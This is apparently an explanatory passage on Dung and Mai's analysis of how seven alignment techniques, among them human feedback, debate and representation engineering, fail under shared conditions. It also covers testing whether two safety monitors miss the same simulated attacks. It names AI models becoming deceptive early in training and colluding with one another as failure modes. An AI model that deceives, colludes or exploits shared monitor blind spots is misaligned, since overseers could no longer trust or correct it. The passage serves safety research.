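- Developers are unwilling to pay what the technique costs, in money or performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models become deceptive early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
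- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

The table counts how many of these conditions would undermine each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Undermined by | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people rate highly | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles | 6 | 0 |
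| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Has two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Alters internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | Trains a model on tasks that a person has split into easier parts | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Would explain and predict without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |

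The first three are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than it would if their weaknesses were unrelated. Dung and Mai based these entries on their own judgement, not on measurements, and call the analysis exploratory. They count iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, although their discussion says it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that work after training, which might fail for different reasons.

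They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because at least one of the two should still work under almost every condition on the list. Only dangerous generalisation undermines both, although debate may also prove too expensive. But the techniques are complementary rather than redundant, so if models become deceptive early, for example, only debate still works and the pair is no more reliable than debate alone.

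Developers cannot establish by testing that safeguards fail together less than once in a billion times, because that would take as many tests as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. But they can test for overlap at higher failure rates. If two monitors each miss 1% of simulated attacks independently, both should miss about 10 of the same attacks out of 100,000. If both miss several hundred, they share a weakness. This test can only detect shared weaknesses to the kinds of attacks that were simulated.
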